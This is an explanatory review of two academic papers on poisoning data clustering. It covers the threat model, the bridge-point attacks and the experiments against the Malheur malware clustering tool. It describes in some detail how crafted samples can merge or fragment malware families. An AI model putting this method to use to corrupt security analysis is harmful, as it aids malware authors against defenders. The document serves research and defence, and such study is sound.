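# Biggio and colleagues' AISec papers on attacks against data clustering (2013 and 2014)

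## What is clustering used for in security, and why would anyone attack it?

Clustering algorithms group similar data points without using labels. Security analysts use them, among other things, to sort malicious programs into families. Two papers from the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) examine what an attacker can do to such a system by supplying part of its data. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) sets out a general model of these attacks and tests it on one common algorithm. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) applies the attack to Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour. Battista Biggio, Ignazio Pillai, Davide Ariu and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari wrote the first paper with Marcello Pelillo of Ca' Foscari University of Venice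 and Samuel Rota Bulò of the research institute FBK-irst in Trento. Biggio, Ariu and Roli wrote the second with Igino Corona and Giorgio Giacinto, also of Cagliari, and Konrad Rieck and Christian Wressnegger of the University of Göttingen. Rieck was also first author of the 2011 article on Malheur's methods.

### Malware families and where the samples come from

To cluster items, an analyst first describes each one by a list of numbers, called its feature vector. For a program that contacts web servers, the list might hold the number of requests it sends, the average length of the addresses and the average size of the replies. Programs with similar lists lie close together, and the algorithm looks for groups of nearby programs. A classifier, by contrast, learns from examples that people have already labelled, say as spam or legitimate mail, and then assigns new items to one of those classes.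 Clustering needs no labels, which makes it attractive where samples arrive faster than people can examine them.

Biggio and colleagues listed several security uses of clustering in 2013. Researchers had clustered internet traffic to spot fast-flux domains, whose operators keep switching the machines behind them, and to trace the tools and sources of attacks on websites. Others had used clustering to find Android malware or repackaged Android apps, which are existing apps that someone has altered and republished. Another system grouped related samples of malware that communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and used the groups to generate signatures, which are patterns for a detector to look for.

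The use that matters most for the two papers is grouping malware into families. Malware authors produce many variants of the same program and compress or scramble the code, so that two variants look unrelated as files but tend to do similar things when they run. Behavioural malware clustering relies on this similarity. The analyst runs each sample in a sandbox (a monitored environment), records its system events or network traffic, and clusters the recordings. According to the 2014 paper's review of the field, Bailey and colleagues were the first to cluster program behaviour, in 2007, by comparing every pair of samples. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of samples, and 1,000 samples give 499,500 pairs, so in 2009 Bayer and colleagues used an approximate method that could handle several thousand samples. Techniques of this kind can reduce the work of analysis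 by orders of magnitude.

Malware authors have an interest in spoiling the clustering. Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that if the clusters no longer match the malware families, detection rates may fall, false alarms may rise, and people cleaning infected machines will find it harder to identify the right removal tool. A malware author may also have a narrower aim, such as getting one program grouped with harmless software without changing how the rest are clustered.

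The way analysts collect malware samples gives attackers an opportunity. Many samples come from honeypots, machines that deliberately expose known weaknesses so that malware will infect them. Others come from public analysis services such as VirusTotal and Anubis, where anyone can submit a file and registered users can collect malware. An attacker may therefore be able to get crafted samples into the data just by submitting them, without breaking into anything. The attacker will usually control only a small percentage of the collection and cannot alter the rest, so the threat depends largely on how much harm that small percentage can do. Statisticians had already studied the stability of clusterings, meaning how much the groups change when the data change a little. In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues doubted that those results could be applied directly, because an attacker generally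 chooses changes to suit the algorithm instead of adding random noise.

### Single linkage, step by step

Both papers attack single-linkage hierarchical clustering, which security systems used widely at the time. The algorithm starts with every point as a cluster of its own. It finds the two clusters that are nearest to each other, merges them, and repeats this until only one cluster is left. The word "single" refers to the way it measures the distance between two clusters A and B, which is the distance between their two closest members:

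d(A, B) = min ‖a − b‖, taken over all a in A and all b in B,

where ‖a − b‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Take five points on a line, at 0, 1, 3, 9 and 10.5. The algorithm merges them in this order:

| Step | Clusters merged | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0} and {1} | 1 |
| 2 | {9} and {10.5} | 1.5 |
| 3 | {0, 1} and {3} | 2 |
| 4 | {0, 1, 3} and {9, 10.5} | 6 |

The dendrogram is the tree that records these merges. Its leaves are the five points, and each merge is a fork at the height of the merge distance. To get clusters from the tree, someone has to choose a distance and cut there, keeping the merges below the cut and undoing those above it. A cut at 4 gives two clusters, {0, 1, 3} and {9, 10.5}. A cut at 1.2 gives four, because only 0 and 1 merge below that distance.

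The last merge depends entirely on the gap between 3 and 9. The other three points could move some way without affecting it. This makes the method sensitive to points in the wrong place. If someone adds a sixth point at 6, it lies 3 away from either side, and with the cut still at 4 all six points fall into one cluster. A point at 30 would do no such damage: it would form a cluster by itself and leave the other five as they were. (In complete linkage, a related method, the two farthest members set the distance between clusters, so that the last merge in the table would come at 10.5.)

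### What researchers already knew about attacking classifiers

Most earlier research on attacks against learning systems dealt with classifiers, and a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley had given it a common vocabulary. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as its running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) applied this scheme to spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), presented at the AISec workshop two years before the first clustering paper, extended the scheme to violations of privacy.

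One axis is the attacker's influence. In a causative attack, the attacker tampers with the data from which the classifier learns. In an exploratory attack, the attacker doesn't affect training and only sends new items to the finished classifier. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" In the causative version, the spammer first sends harmless mail with the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", and waits until the filter has retrained on it. A filter that ignores word order cannot distinguish the two messages, so it may then let the advertisement through. In the exploratory version, the spammer replaces the most suspicious words with less common synonyms to try to get past the existing filter.

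Attacks also differ in specificity, from targeted to indiscriminate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated both in 2008 on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. Their indiscriminate attack, the dictionary attack, uses messages containing a very large vocabulary, up to every word in the victim's language. After SpamBayes has trained on these messages as spam, it treats every word in them as more suspicious and starts blocking ordinary mail of all kinds. Access to 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. In the targeted attack, the attacker guesses some of the words that a specific email will contain and puts only those into the attack messages, perhaps with some padding to disguise the purpose, so that the filter blocks that email.

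The remaining axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack makes the classifier let through something it should have stopped, such as spam. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The dictionary attack is of this kind, since a user who keeps losing legitimate mail is likely to switch the filter off. A privacy attack uses the filter's responses to infer something confidential about the mail it was trained on.

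Huang and colleagues also considered separately what an attacker might know about the learning algorithm, the features and the data. They described an insertion model, in which the attacker adds a limited number of items but can make them look like anything, and an alteration model, in which the attacker can change any item by a limited amount. Much of the 2013 paper's attack model has a precedent in this work on classifiers.

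However, some of that work relied heavily on labels. The Berkeley group's defence against the dictionary attack trains the filter twice, with and without a suspect message, and discards the message if it causes substantially more errors on a set of emails whose correct labels are known. The defence rejected every dictionary message in their tests. An analyst clustering new malware may have no such labels for the samples.

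### Earlier attacks on learning without labels

Researchers had already poisoned anomaly detectors, which learn without labels by modeling normal data and flag whatever departs from it. Huang and colleagues described their earlier study of a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which put a service out of action by flooding it with traffic. The detector monitored 54 links of the Abilene backbone network and used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which traffic varied most. It treated traffic that fitted those directions as normal. During the week in which the detector was learning, the attacker in the study added spurious traffic, or chaff, along the route of the planned flood. This made traffic on that route vary more, so large surges there no longer stood out.

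An attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry, and who added enough chaff to raise average traffic on the links by 10%, got 28% of later floods past the detector, compared with 3.67% without poisoning. Starting with a little chaff and adding more each week also worked, because each week's detector had learned from the previous week's poisoned traffic. Slower increases took many weeks but were harder to notice.

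The group had also analysed a simpler detector that draws a sphere around the normal data. If this detector never discards old data, the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the sphere has to move, but the detector also adapts less and less to ordinary change. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis in 2010 to more realistic rules for discarding data and a more realistic attack.

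These studies showed that poisoning does not require labels, but they did not answer the question for clustering. An anomaly detector classifies each item as normal or anomalous, and the attacker succeeds when it classifies the real attack as normal. A clustering algorithm only returns groups, so researchers must decide what counts as damage to a grouping before they can measure an attack on it.

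Attacks on clustering also predate the AISec papers. In *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, a 2007 master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, Dutrisac developed ways to subvert three common techniques for analysing surveillance data, including cluster analysis. Dutrisac saw counter-surveillance as a way to check surveillance practices and protect privacy and civil liberties, a motive quite unlike a malware author's. In *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008) considered people who want to conceal their activities in a database. Those activities make their records unusual, but only slightly, because they try to appear normal. The records form small clusters at the fringes of normal ones, where many mainstream algorithms cannot detect them. Adding a few carefully chosen records was enough to subvert more sophisticated algorithms as well. In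 *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery*, Skillicorn (2009) returned to the wider problem of analysing data when adversaries keep adapting.

The 2013 paper credits Dutrisac and Skillicorn with first identifying the problem and with two specific techniques. The first is to hide a point by placing it close enough to the border of an existing cluster. On the line of five points, a record at 13 is 2.5 away from the right-hand cluster and joins it at a cut of 4, however little it resembles the record at 9. The second is the bridge, a point between two clusters that causes the algorithm to merge them, like the point at 6. The AISec attacks therefore use a technique that was already known before 2013. Biggio and colleagues found that the field lacked a framework for systematically testing the security of clustering algorithms, and they knew of no work that proposed specific countermeasures.

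## How did the 2013 paper carry the analysis from classifiers to clustering?

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues kept the outline of earlier work on classifiers, which was to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability and then derive the best attack these allow. They drew most directly on *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014), a journal article already available as a preprint. In that article every sample has a label, legitimate or malicious, and an attack does harm by causing misclassifications. Clustering has no such labels, so they had to redefine most of the framework.

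### Goals, capability and knowledge without labels

Clustering algorithms have no "legitimate" class for an attacker to get a malicious sample into, so the 2013 paper defines an integrity attack as one that changes the grouping of chosen samples while disturbing the rest as little as possible. An availability attack changes the grouping of all the data as much as possible. This definition measures change rather than error, so if the original clusters matched the malware families badly, an attack could improve them and still count as a success. The paper also mentions privacy attacks, which would reverse-engineer the clustering to learn about a system's users, but does not develop them.

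The attacker's capability becomes simpler because clustering has no test phase. Only causative attacks remain, in which the attacker manipulates the data to be clustered. In the paper's scenario, the attacker can add samples up to a maximum number. There may also be a limit on how much each sample can change, because a malicious program may stop working if its author alters it too much.

The paper distinguishes four things an attacker might know:

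- the data, whether all of it, a part, or only a substitute set from the same source (a honeypot, for instance);
- the features, either all of them or only some;
- the clustering algorithm, including the rule for choosing the cut;
- the algorithm's parameters and how the analyst has set them.

The classifier version also included the trained classifier and any feedback from it, such as the labels it returns for test queries. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four things listed. Every experiment in the 2013 paper assumes perfect knowledge because the authors wanted to examine the worst case first.

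### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let D be the original data, f the clustering algorithm and C = f(D) the clustering it produces. The attacker starts with a set of samples A and turns it into a set A′, which goes into the data. In its general form, the attacker's problem is to

maximise E<sub>θ∼μ</sub>[g(A′; θ)], subject to A′ ∈ Ω(A).

Here g scores how well A′ serves the attacker's goal, and Ω(A) contains every set the attacker can make from A. Each θ is one complete description of the system, covering the data, the algorithm and its settings. An attacker who is unsure which description is true assigns probabilities μ to the possibilities and maximises the average score, denoted by E. With perfect knowledge, there is only one possible description, so the attacker maximises g directly.

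To fill in g, the authors needed a measure of how far two clusterings of the same data differ. They wrote each clustering as a table Y with a row for every sample and a column for every cluster, putting a 1 where a sample belongs to a cluster and a 0 elsewhere. Comparing two such tables directly would be no use, because the numbering of clusters is arbitrary and their number can change. Multiplying Y by its own transpose gets round this. The product YYᵀ has a row and a column for every sample, and its entries are 1 for two samples in the same cluster and 0 for two samples in different ones. The clustering distance is

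d<sub>c</sub>(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖<sub>F</sub>,

where the subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm: square all the entries, add them up and take the square root. Each entry on which the clusterings disagree contributes 1 to the sum, and each pair of samples occupies two entries, (i, j) and (j, i). So d<sub>c</sub> is the square root of the number of ordered pairs on which the two clusterings disagree. Both AISec papers describe it more loosely as a count of pairs. Its square is a known quantity, the Mirkin metric, which, as Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, notes, equals twice the number of disagreeing pairs.

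In their survey *Comparing Clusterings*, Wagner and Wagner (2007) criticised the Mirkin metric for being very sensitive to cluster sizes, which matters for reading the results. Merging two clusters of 100 samples changes 10,000 pairs and gives a d<sub>c</sub> of about 141, while merging one sample into a cluster of 100 changes 100 pairs and gives about 14. An attacker who maximises d<sub>c</sub> will therefore concentrate on large clusters, even though an analyst may care just as much about a small, new malware family.

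With this distance, the poisoning attack under perfect knowledge is to

maximise d<sub>c</sub>(C, f<sub>D</sub>(D ∪ A′)), subject to A′ ∈ Ω<sub>p</sub>.

The subscript in f<sub>D</sub> means that the algorithm clusters all the samples, including the attack samples, but the comparison covers only the original ones. Otherwise, as Biggio and colleagues explained in 2014, the attack samples could bias the measurement of their own effect. The constraint Ω<sub>p</sub> allows up to m attack samples, with feature values inside fixed bounds such as the smallest box that encloses the data. The starting set A is empty because the 2013 paper did not require the poisoning samples to do anything malicious apart from spoiling the clustering. More recent work still compares the clusterings before and after the attack, but uses other measures. In *Sonic* (2026), for example, Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues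 minimise a similarity score between the two clusterings.

In an obfuscation attack the samples in A already exist and the attacker wants them in particular clusters. The attacker specifies a target clustering C<sup>t</sup>, which agrees with C on all the original samples and puts the attack samples where the attacker wants them, and then tries to

minimise d<sub>c</sub>(C<sup>t</sup>, f(D ∪ A′)), subject to d<sub>s</sub>(A, A′) ≤ d<sub>max</sub>.

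The comparison now includes the attack samples because their position is what matters. The quantity d<sub>s</sub> is the largest straight-line distance that any attack sample has moved from its starting point, and d<sub>max</sub> is the upper limit on that distance.

### Building a bridge

Neither problem has a neat solution for single-linkage clustering, because no formula predicts how the clusters will change when the attacker adds points. An attacker could try a huge number of random attack sets and keep the best, but would have to cluster all the data again for each one. To find a shortcut, Biggio and colleagues computed d<sub>c</sub> for different positions of a single attack point in two-dimensional data. The maximum lay between two fairly close clusters, where the point acts as a bridge, as Dutrisac and Skillicorn had already described.

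The attacker uses the dendrogram to find places for bridges. Cutting it into k clusters undoes the top k − 1 merges, each of which corresponds to a link between two points, one from each of the merged clusters. The midpoints of these links give the attacker k − 1 candidates, one of which is added to the data. The attacker then clusters the enlarged data, finds the new candidates and picks another, repeating this until the allowance of added points runs out. The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available each time and never revisits an earlier choice.

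A single bridge point can merge two clusters. In a small example, six points lie on a line in two groups, at 0, 1, 2 and at 3.8, 4.8, 5.8. Neighbours within each group are 1 apart and the gap between the groups is 1.8, so a cut at 1.5 gives two clusters of three. The attacker adds a point at 2.9, the midpoint of the only link between the clusters. No gap is now longer than 1, so the same cut puts every point in one cluster. The nine pairs of original points that were in different clusters are now together, which makes 18 ordered pairs and a d<sub>c</sub> of √18, or about 4.24.

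The 2013 paper does not keep the cut where it was. It assumes that after each attack point the defender picks whichever cut brings the clustering closest to the original. The line then offers three possibilities:

| Cut | Clusters among the original six points | d<sub>c</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Six single points | √12 ≈ 3.46 |
| Between 0.9 and 1 | {2, 3.8} and four single points | √14 ≈ 3.74 |
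| Above 1 | One cluster of six | √18 ≈ 4.24 |

The defender's least bad choice is a cut that leaves six single points. A cut applies one height to the whole tree, and the links to the bridge (0.9) are shorter than the links inside the clusters (1), so any cut that removes the bridge also breaks up both clusters. If the points in each cluster had been 0.5 apart, a cut at 0.7 would have isolated the attack point and restored the original clusters exactly.

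This assumption explains why the 2013 results mostly show clusters breaking into fragments, even though a bridge is meant to join them. Biggio and colleagues conceded that the rule may not be realistic, since a real defender choosing the cut does not know what the clustering would have been without the attack. They used it because it gives the least damage that a given attack can do. The experiments also assume that the attacker knows everything.

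There remains the question of which candidate to add. The paper tests three ways of choosing:

- **Bridge (Best)** adds each candidate in turn, reruns the clustering, and keeps the one that raises d<sub>c</sub> most. This takes k − 1 runs of the algorithm for every attack point.
- **Bridge (Hard)** avoids the reruns. It assumes that each candidate would merge the two clusters on either side, works out d<sub>c</sub> on that assumption, and takes the highest value. In effect it picks the bridge between the largest clusters.
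- **Bridge (Soft)** makes the same assumption but replaces definite membership with probabilities, so that a point near two clusters belongs partly to each.

The soft version is meant to offset a weakness of the greedy method, which evaluates only one added point at a time. Suppose a gap of 4 separates two large clusters and the cut stays at 1.5. A point in the middle leaves two gaps of 2 and joins nothing, so Bridge (Best) finds no gain from adding it. Three evenly spaced points would leave gaps of 1 and join the clusters. The soft version uses probabilities in place of zeros and ones, so d<sub>c</sub> changes smoothly and the first step towards a large merger can already count as a gain.

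To get the probabilities, the attacker estimates how densely each cluster's points surround a given sample, using a bell-shaped weight whose width depends on a parameter h, and also takes account of the cluster's size. The authors set h to the average distance between pairs of samples. (They write that too small an h makes all clusters equally likely and too large an h gives definite assignments. Their formula implies the reverse for small h, while a very large h makes each cluster's probability depend only on its size.)

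### The poisoning experiments

Biggio and colleagues ran the attack five times on each of three kinds of data, with a new random selection of samples each time. They compared the bridge methods with two baselines. Random puts a point at a random position in the box that encloses the data. Random (Best) draws k − 1 such points, as many as Bridge (Best) tries, and keeps the most damaging one.

The simplest data set consisted of 80 artificial points in two banana-shaped groups, which the authors divided into four clusters. They added up to 20 attack points, or 20% of the final data, and let the defender choose any number of clusters from 2 to 50. The number of clusters rose from four to between about 7 and 14, depending on the method. The bridges clearly did more damage than the random points, but in a small, two-dimensional space even random points had a noticeable effect.

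The malware experiment was closer to practice, using a simplified version of the existing system that generates signatures for HTTP malware. Biggio and colleagues kept only the first of the system's two clustering stages and replaced its original algorithm with single linkage, which earlier tests had shown made little difference to cluster quality. They described each sample by six numbers: its counts of GET and POST requests (the two usual ways of fetching and sending web data), and the averages of address length, number of parameters, amount of data sent by POST, and response length. For each run, they drew 475 of 1,000 distinct samples collected in March 2010 and added up to 25 attack samples, at most 5% of the total.

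The data started with about nine clusters, according to a standard index of how compact and well separated clusters are. The most effective attacks, Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard), raised this to about 20 to 25. Bridge (Soft) gradually became the more effective of the two as the attacker's share of the data approached 5%, which the authors attributed to distant clusters that no single point could connect. Random had no effect on the existing clusters because each random point ended up in a cluster of its own.

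The third test used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, and the brightness of each pixel is a feature, which makes 784 features. The authors took 330 images each of 0, 1 and 6, 990 in all, and allowed 10 attack images. With about two attack images, or 0.2% of the data, the number of clusters had already risen from 3 to 100, the most the experiment permitted. The first attack images looked like blends of the digits they were meant to connect, a 0 with a 6 and a 1 with a 6. The random images were just noise and had no effect, so the extra dimensions protected the clustering only against careless attacks.

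The digit result needs some caution. To get three clean clusters at the start, the authors drew the images from the 700 of each digit closest to that digit's average, so the starting point was tidier than raw data would be. The cluster count also reached its maximum almost at once, so the experiment could not show how much more damage the remaining attack images might have done.

Two more measures, Split and Merge, show how the clustering was damaged. Split is the number of final clusters that an initial cluster is spread across, and Merge is the number of initial clusters represented in a final cluster. Both equal 1 when the clustering is undisturbed. The table gives Split first and Merge second, at the full number of attack samples.

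| Attack | Banana-shaped data (20%) | Malware (5%) | Digits (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |

The paper's formulas define Split and Merge by the worst-affected cluster, but the published values only make sense as averages over clusters. A maximum is a whole number, and five whole numbers cannot average 33.9. The paper also gives the initial number of malware clusters as about nine in one place and three in another, and reading the values as averages supports the figure of nine. On that reading, dividing Split by Merge gives the growth in the number of clusters, which is about 2.5-fold for Bridge (Soft). Growth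 of that size from nine clusters gives about 22, in line with the reported 20 to 25.

In all three data sets, the stronger bridge attacks split clusters far more than they mixed them. The effect was most extreme on the digits, where each initial cluster ended up in about 34 pieces and almost every piece still contained samples of only one digit. With a similar result on malware, an analyst would have dozens of small groups to examine instead of a few, but would seldom find two families in one group. Bridge (Best) mixed clusters somewhat more and split them less on the banana-shaped and malware data. The differences between Soft and Hard are small compared with the variation from run to run. On the malware data, for example, their Split values have standard deviations of 0.84 and 0.73.

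### Hiding a 3 among the 6s

The obfuscation experiment used the same three digits and added 100 images of a 3, which at first formed a fourth cluster. The attacker wanted the 3s to join the 6s while the 0s and 1s stayed as they were. The attacker moved each 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6, stopping at the 6 or at the maximum change d<sub>max</sub>, whichever came first. The defender again had a favourable cut, this time the one that came closest to the clustering with the 3s unaltered.

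As d<sub>max</sub> grew, the cluster of 3s broke into two or three pieces before it fully merged with the 6s, because the defender's cut kept some of the 3s separate for as long as possible. When d<sub>max</sub> reached about 3 to 4, the attack succeeded almost perfectly, and the algorithm returned three clusters with the 3s and 6s together. A distance of 3 corresponds to turning nine pixels from black to white, or to changing every pixel by about a tenth of its range. The altered images still looked much like 3s, which is important to an attacker whose samples have to keep their original function.

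Beyond a change of 4, the attack partly failed. The number of clusters went back up to four, and some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to bridges that the attack had created by accident. At a change of 3 or 4, some altered images lay between the two groups and connected them. Pushing these images further towards the 6s opened a gap behind them, which let the algorithm separate the remaining 3s. The authors suggested that a cleverer attacker might alter only a few samples and place them as bridges, but they did not test this.

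## Could the attack defeat a working malware analysis tool?

The 2013 malware experiment used a simplified copy of an existing system, with six numbers per sample that the attacker could set almost freely. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues attacked Malheur, a malware analysis tool that anyone could download for free. Konrad Rieck, who developed Malheur, was a co-author, so the team is unlikely to have misunderstood the tool or set it up badly.

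Analysts used Malheur in practice. Malwarebytes' *Automatic Analysis Using Malheur And Cuckoo* (2015) explains how to switch it on inside Cuckoo, a sandbox for running malware, and gives an example in which it grouped three reports. A manual check found the same type of ransomware in all three. Development seems to have stopped since then. Ecosyste.ms' *Malheur*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, lists the last code change as May 2019.

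### How Malheur sorts programs

Malheur starts from sandbox recordings of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another process. It represents each program as a vector with one entry for each short sequence of q successive calls. The entry is 1 if the program produced that sequence at least once and 0 otherwise.

Some programs do far more than others, so Malheur then scales each vector to length 1. A program with 10 features ends up with 1/√10, or about 0.32, in ten positions and 0 everywhere else. After scaling, the distance between two programs depends only on how many features each has (a and b) and how many they share (s):

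distance = √(2 − 2s/√(ab)).

Two programs with identical features are 0 apart, and two with nothing in common are √2 apart, or about 1.41.

Malheur clusters these vectors by single or complete linkage. It can also assign a new program to an existing cluster if the program's vector lies close enough to the cluster's members. Damage to the clusters would therefore probably also affect how Malheur assigns later programs, though the experiments did not test this.

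### A bridge made only of additions

In the 2013 paper, the attacker could place a bridge at the midpoint between two samples. Malheur's vectors seldom allow this, because a program either produces an event sequence or doesn't. The attacker must also find a program that behaves as the vector describes, which is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Biggio and colleagues restricted the attacker to changes that should keep the malware working. Each attack sample starts as a copy of a real malware sample from the collection, and the attacker can add features but not remove them. Removing a system call could break the program, whereas adding behaviour leaves the original instructions in place. The attacker needs the sample to stay malicious mainly so that it gets into the collection, since analysts might discard a harmless program.

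To build a bridge between two programs, the attacker copies the one with fewer features and adds features that only the other one has, until the copy is about equally far from both. For example, two programs with 10 features each, 8 of them shared, lie 0.63 apart. Copying one and adding the 2 features it lacks gives a 12-feature sample that lies 0.42 from each program. With the cut at 0.49, the average value in the experiments on older malware, the new sample joins the two previously separate programs into one cluster.

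This works less well the fewer features the programs share. The table gives the distances for pairs of programs with 10 features each and shows whether the combined sample would join them at the two average cuts in the experiments.

| Features shared | Distance between the programs | Distance from combined sample to each | Joined at 0.49? | Joined at 0.63? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.42 | Yes | Yes |
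| 6 | 0.89 | 0.56 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.65 | No | No |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.71 | No | No |

If the two programs share only 2 features, the combined sample has 18 and doesn't closely resemble either program. It ends up in its own cluster, as most random samples did in the 2013 paper.

### The experiments on old and new malware

The team used two collections of malware samples. The older one, which Malheur's developers had used in their own tests, held 3,131 samples gathered over three years up to August 2009. The newer one held 657 samples that the team collected from five of the ten most common detections of 2013, with labels from Kaspersky's antivirus scanner. Two of the five labels contain "Generic" and look more like catch-all categories than malware families, so agreement with the labels is a weaker test on this collection.

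The researchers split each collection randomly in half, used one half to choose the cut and the other to test the attack, and repeated this five times. They chose the cut with the highest F-measure, which combines precision and recall. Precision is high when each cluster contains mostly one family, and recall is high when each family stays mostly in one cluster. If all 657 newer samples fell into one cluster, recall would be perfect, but precision would be 23%, the share of the largest family, and the F-measure would be 0.37. The chosen cuts averaged 0.49 for the older collection and 0.63 for the newer one.

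Three of the six strategies were the bridge attacks from 2013 (Best, Hard and Soft). Random now copied a random malware sample and added a random number of features, and Random (Best) again kept the most damaging of several attempts. The sixth, F-measure (Best), used the same candidates as Bridge (Best) but chose the one that lowered the F-measure most, which requires knowing the true families.

The attack worked very well on the older collection. The test half started with about 40 clusters, and Bridge (Best) reduced them to 5 when attack samples made up 2% of the data. At 5%, all the original clusters had merged into one. Hard and Soft needed slightly more samples to do similar damage. Random had no effect, and Random (Best) did only slightly better.

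Two percent of the test half is a little over 30 samples, and these removed about 35 clusters, or roughly one each. This suggests that the number of samples an attacker needs depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of programs. In a collection ten times as large with the same 40 clusters, a similar number of well-placed samples might do the same damage while being a much smaller percentage of the data.

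Bridge (Best) did about as much harm as F-measure (Best). An attacker can therefore do nearly as much harm by only trying to change the clustering as much as possible, without knowing which samples belong to which family, as an attacker who has that knowledge.

On the newer collection, the bridge attacks also merged clusters, but adding more samples stopped having an effect before everything was in one cluster. The remaining candidates lay too far from the programs they were meant to connect. Biggio and colleagues tentatively suggested that having fewer features to add may be why. But this collection had 78 distinct features, only slightly fewer than the older collection's 85. The cut was also looser, which should have made bridging easier. The remaining clusters may have had too little behaviour in common, like the last two rows of the table.

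An attacker might still be able to bridge even those gaps. With a cut of 0.63, one combined sample fails to connect the two programs that share only 2 of their 10 features. Three samples would succeed if the attacker also added a copy of each program with 4 of the other's features. The gaps in this chain are 0.56, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.56, all below the cut. Bridge (Best) would miss the chain because it evaluates one sample at a time, so the stall may be partly a limit of the search method.

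The damage on the newer collection was also much greater than Biggio and colleagues' description suggests. They reported that the clustering distance, d<sub>c</sub>, reached 250 for Bridge (Best), and explained this as 250 pairs of samples, out of 329 samples, that had changed their assignment. But d<sub>c</sub> is a square root, so a value of 250 means that the two clusterings disagree on 62,500 ordered pairs, or 31,250 pairs if each is counted once. The 329 samples form 53,956 pairs, so the attack changed about 58% of them. If all these changes were mergers, at least about 230 samples must have ended up in a single cluster.

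### Why the clusters merged this time

In 2013, nearly the same attack had mostly split clusters into fragments. The results differ because the defender in the earlier experiments chose the cut again after every attack sample to limit the damage.

In the 2014 paper, the researchers set the cut distance on the first half of the data and kept it for the second. (An earlier passage repeats the 2013 rule, but the experimental set-up describes a calibrated cut, and the results fit that.) With a fixed cut distance, single linkage puts two samples in the same cluster whenever a chain of samples connects them with no gap longer than that distance. New samples can create such chains but cannot break existing ones, so poisoning can only merge clusters, not split them.

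A fixed cut is closer to what an analyst would do, since nobody in practice has a clean clustering to compare with the poisoned one. With a fixed cut, the attack merges clusters instead of fragmenting them. Most of the fragments in the 2013 paper still contained one kind of sample each, so an analyst could have recombined them with some effort. A merged cluster mixes families, and a signature or removal tool based on it may not work for any of them. However, an analyst who usually sees 40 clusters and then finds 5 has good reason to suspect that something is wrong.

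### How realistic was the attack?

The attacker again had perfect knowledge. Malheur's code is public, so it is fair to assume that the attacker knows the features and the algorithm, but not that the attacker knows the data. Biggio and colleagues left the case of an attacker with only similar data to future work. They argued that an attacker who didn't know the cut could estimate it on the low side and use more samples to be safe.

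Biggio and colleagues also ran Malheur in its simplest configuration, with sequences one event long and events recorded at the coarsest level of detail. Each feature therefore records only whether a program ever made a certain kind of call. This makes the features largely independent, so the attacker can add one without disturbing the others. With sequences of two events, a program that makes calls A, B and C in that order has the features AB and BC. Inserting X between A and B adds AX and XB but removes AB, and putting X at the end adds CX even if the attacker doesn't want it. Biggio and colleagues accepted that their setting made the attack somewhat easier, but argued that earlier work on evading intrusion detectors had already produced artificial sequences of system calls, and that malware authors control everything their programs do.

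A bigger departure from normal use was that the team turned off Malheur's prototypes. To avoid comparing every pair of programs, Malheur can select a small set of representative ones and cluster only those. Biggio and colleagues say this amounts to a first round of clustering similar to complete linkage, and that the attack would have needed substantial changes to work with it. Analysts would want this feature for large collections, so the results don't show how well Malheur would resist the attack when clustering a large collection.

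The attack samples may never have existed as programs. Biggio and colleagues named the construction of real malware samples as the main difficulty of the work, but the procedure they describe changes feature vectors. They report no test in which they built the altered programs, ran them in the sandbox again and checked that the recordings showed the intended features. Adding behaviour to a program is plausible, especially in the simple setting they used. But a sandbox may fail to record an added event, or an added call may trigger further events, and either would move the sample away from its intended position.

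They replied more broadly that the weakness lies in the clustering algorithm, so changing the features could hardly fix it. This is slightly at odds with their own explanation of the stall, that a smaller set of features had limited the attacker. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that a few dozen suitable vectors can ruin the clustering in the configuration they tested.

### Have attackers poisoned malware collections?

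Attackers have fed crafted files into the systems that security companies use to collect malware. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly identified a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a utility program as malicious, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, traced the errors to hundreds of crafted files that had reached Microsoft's automated systems the day before. The files were clean but contained fragments of the patterns that antivirus products look for.

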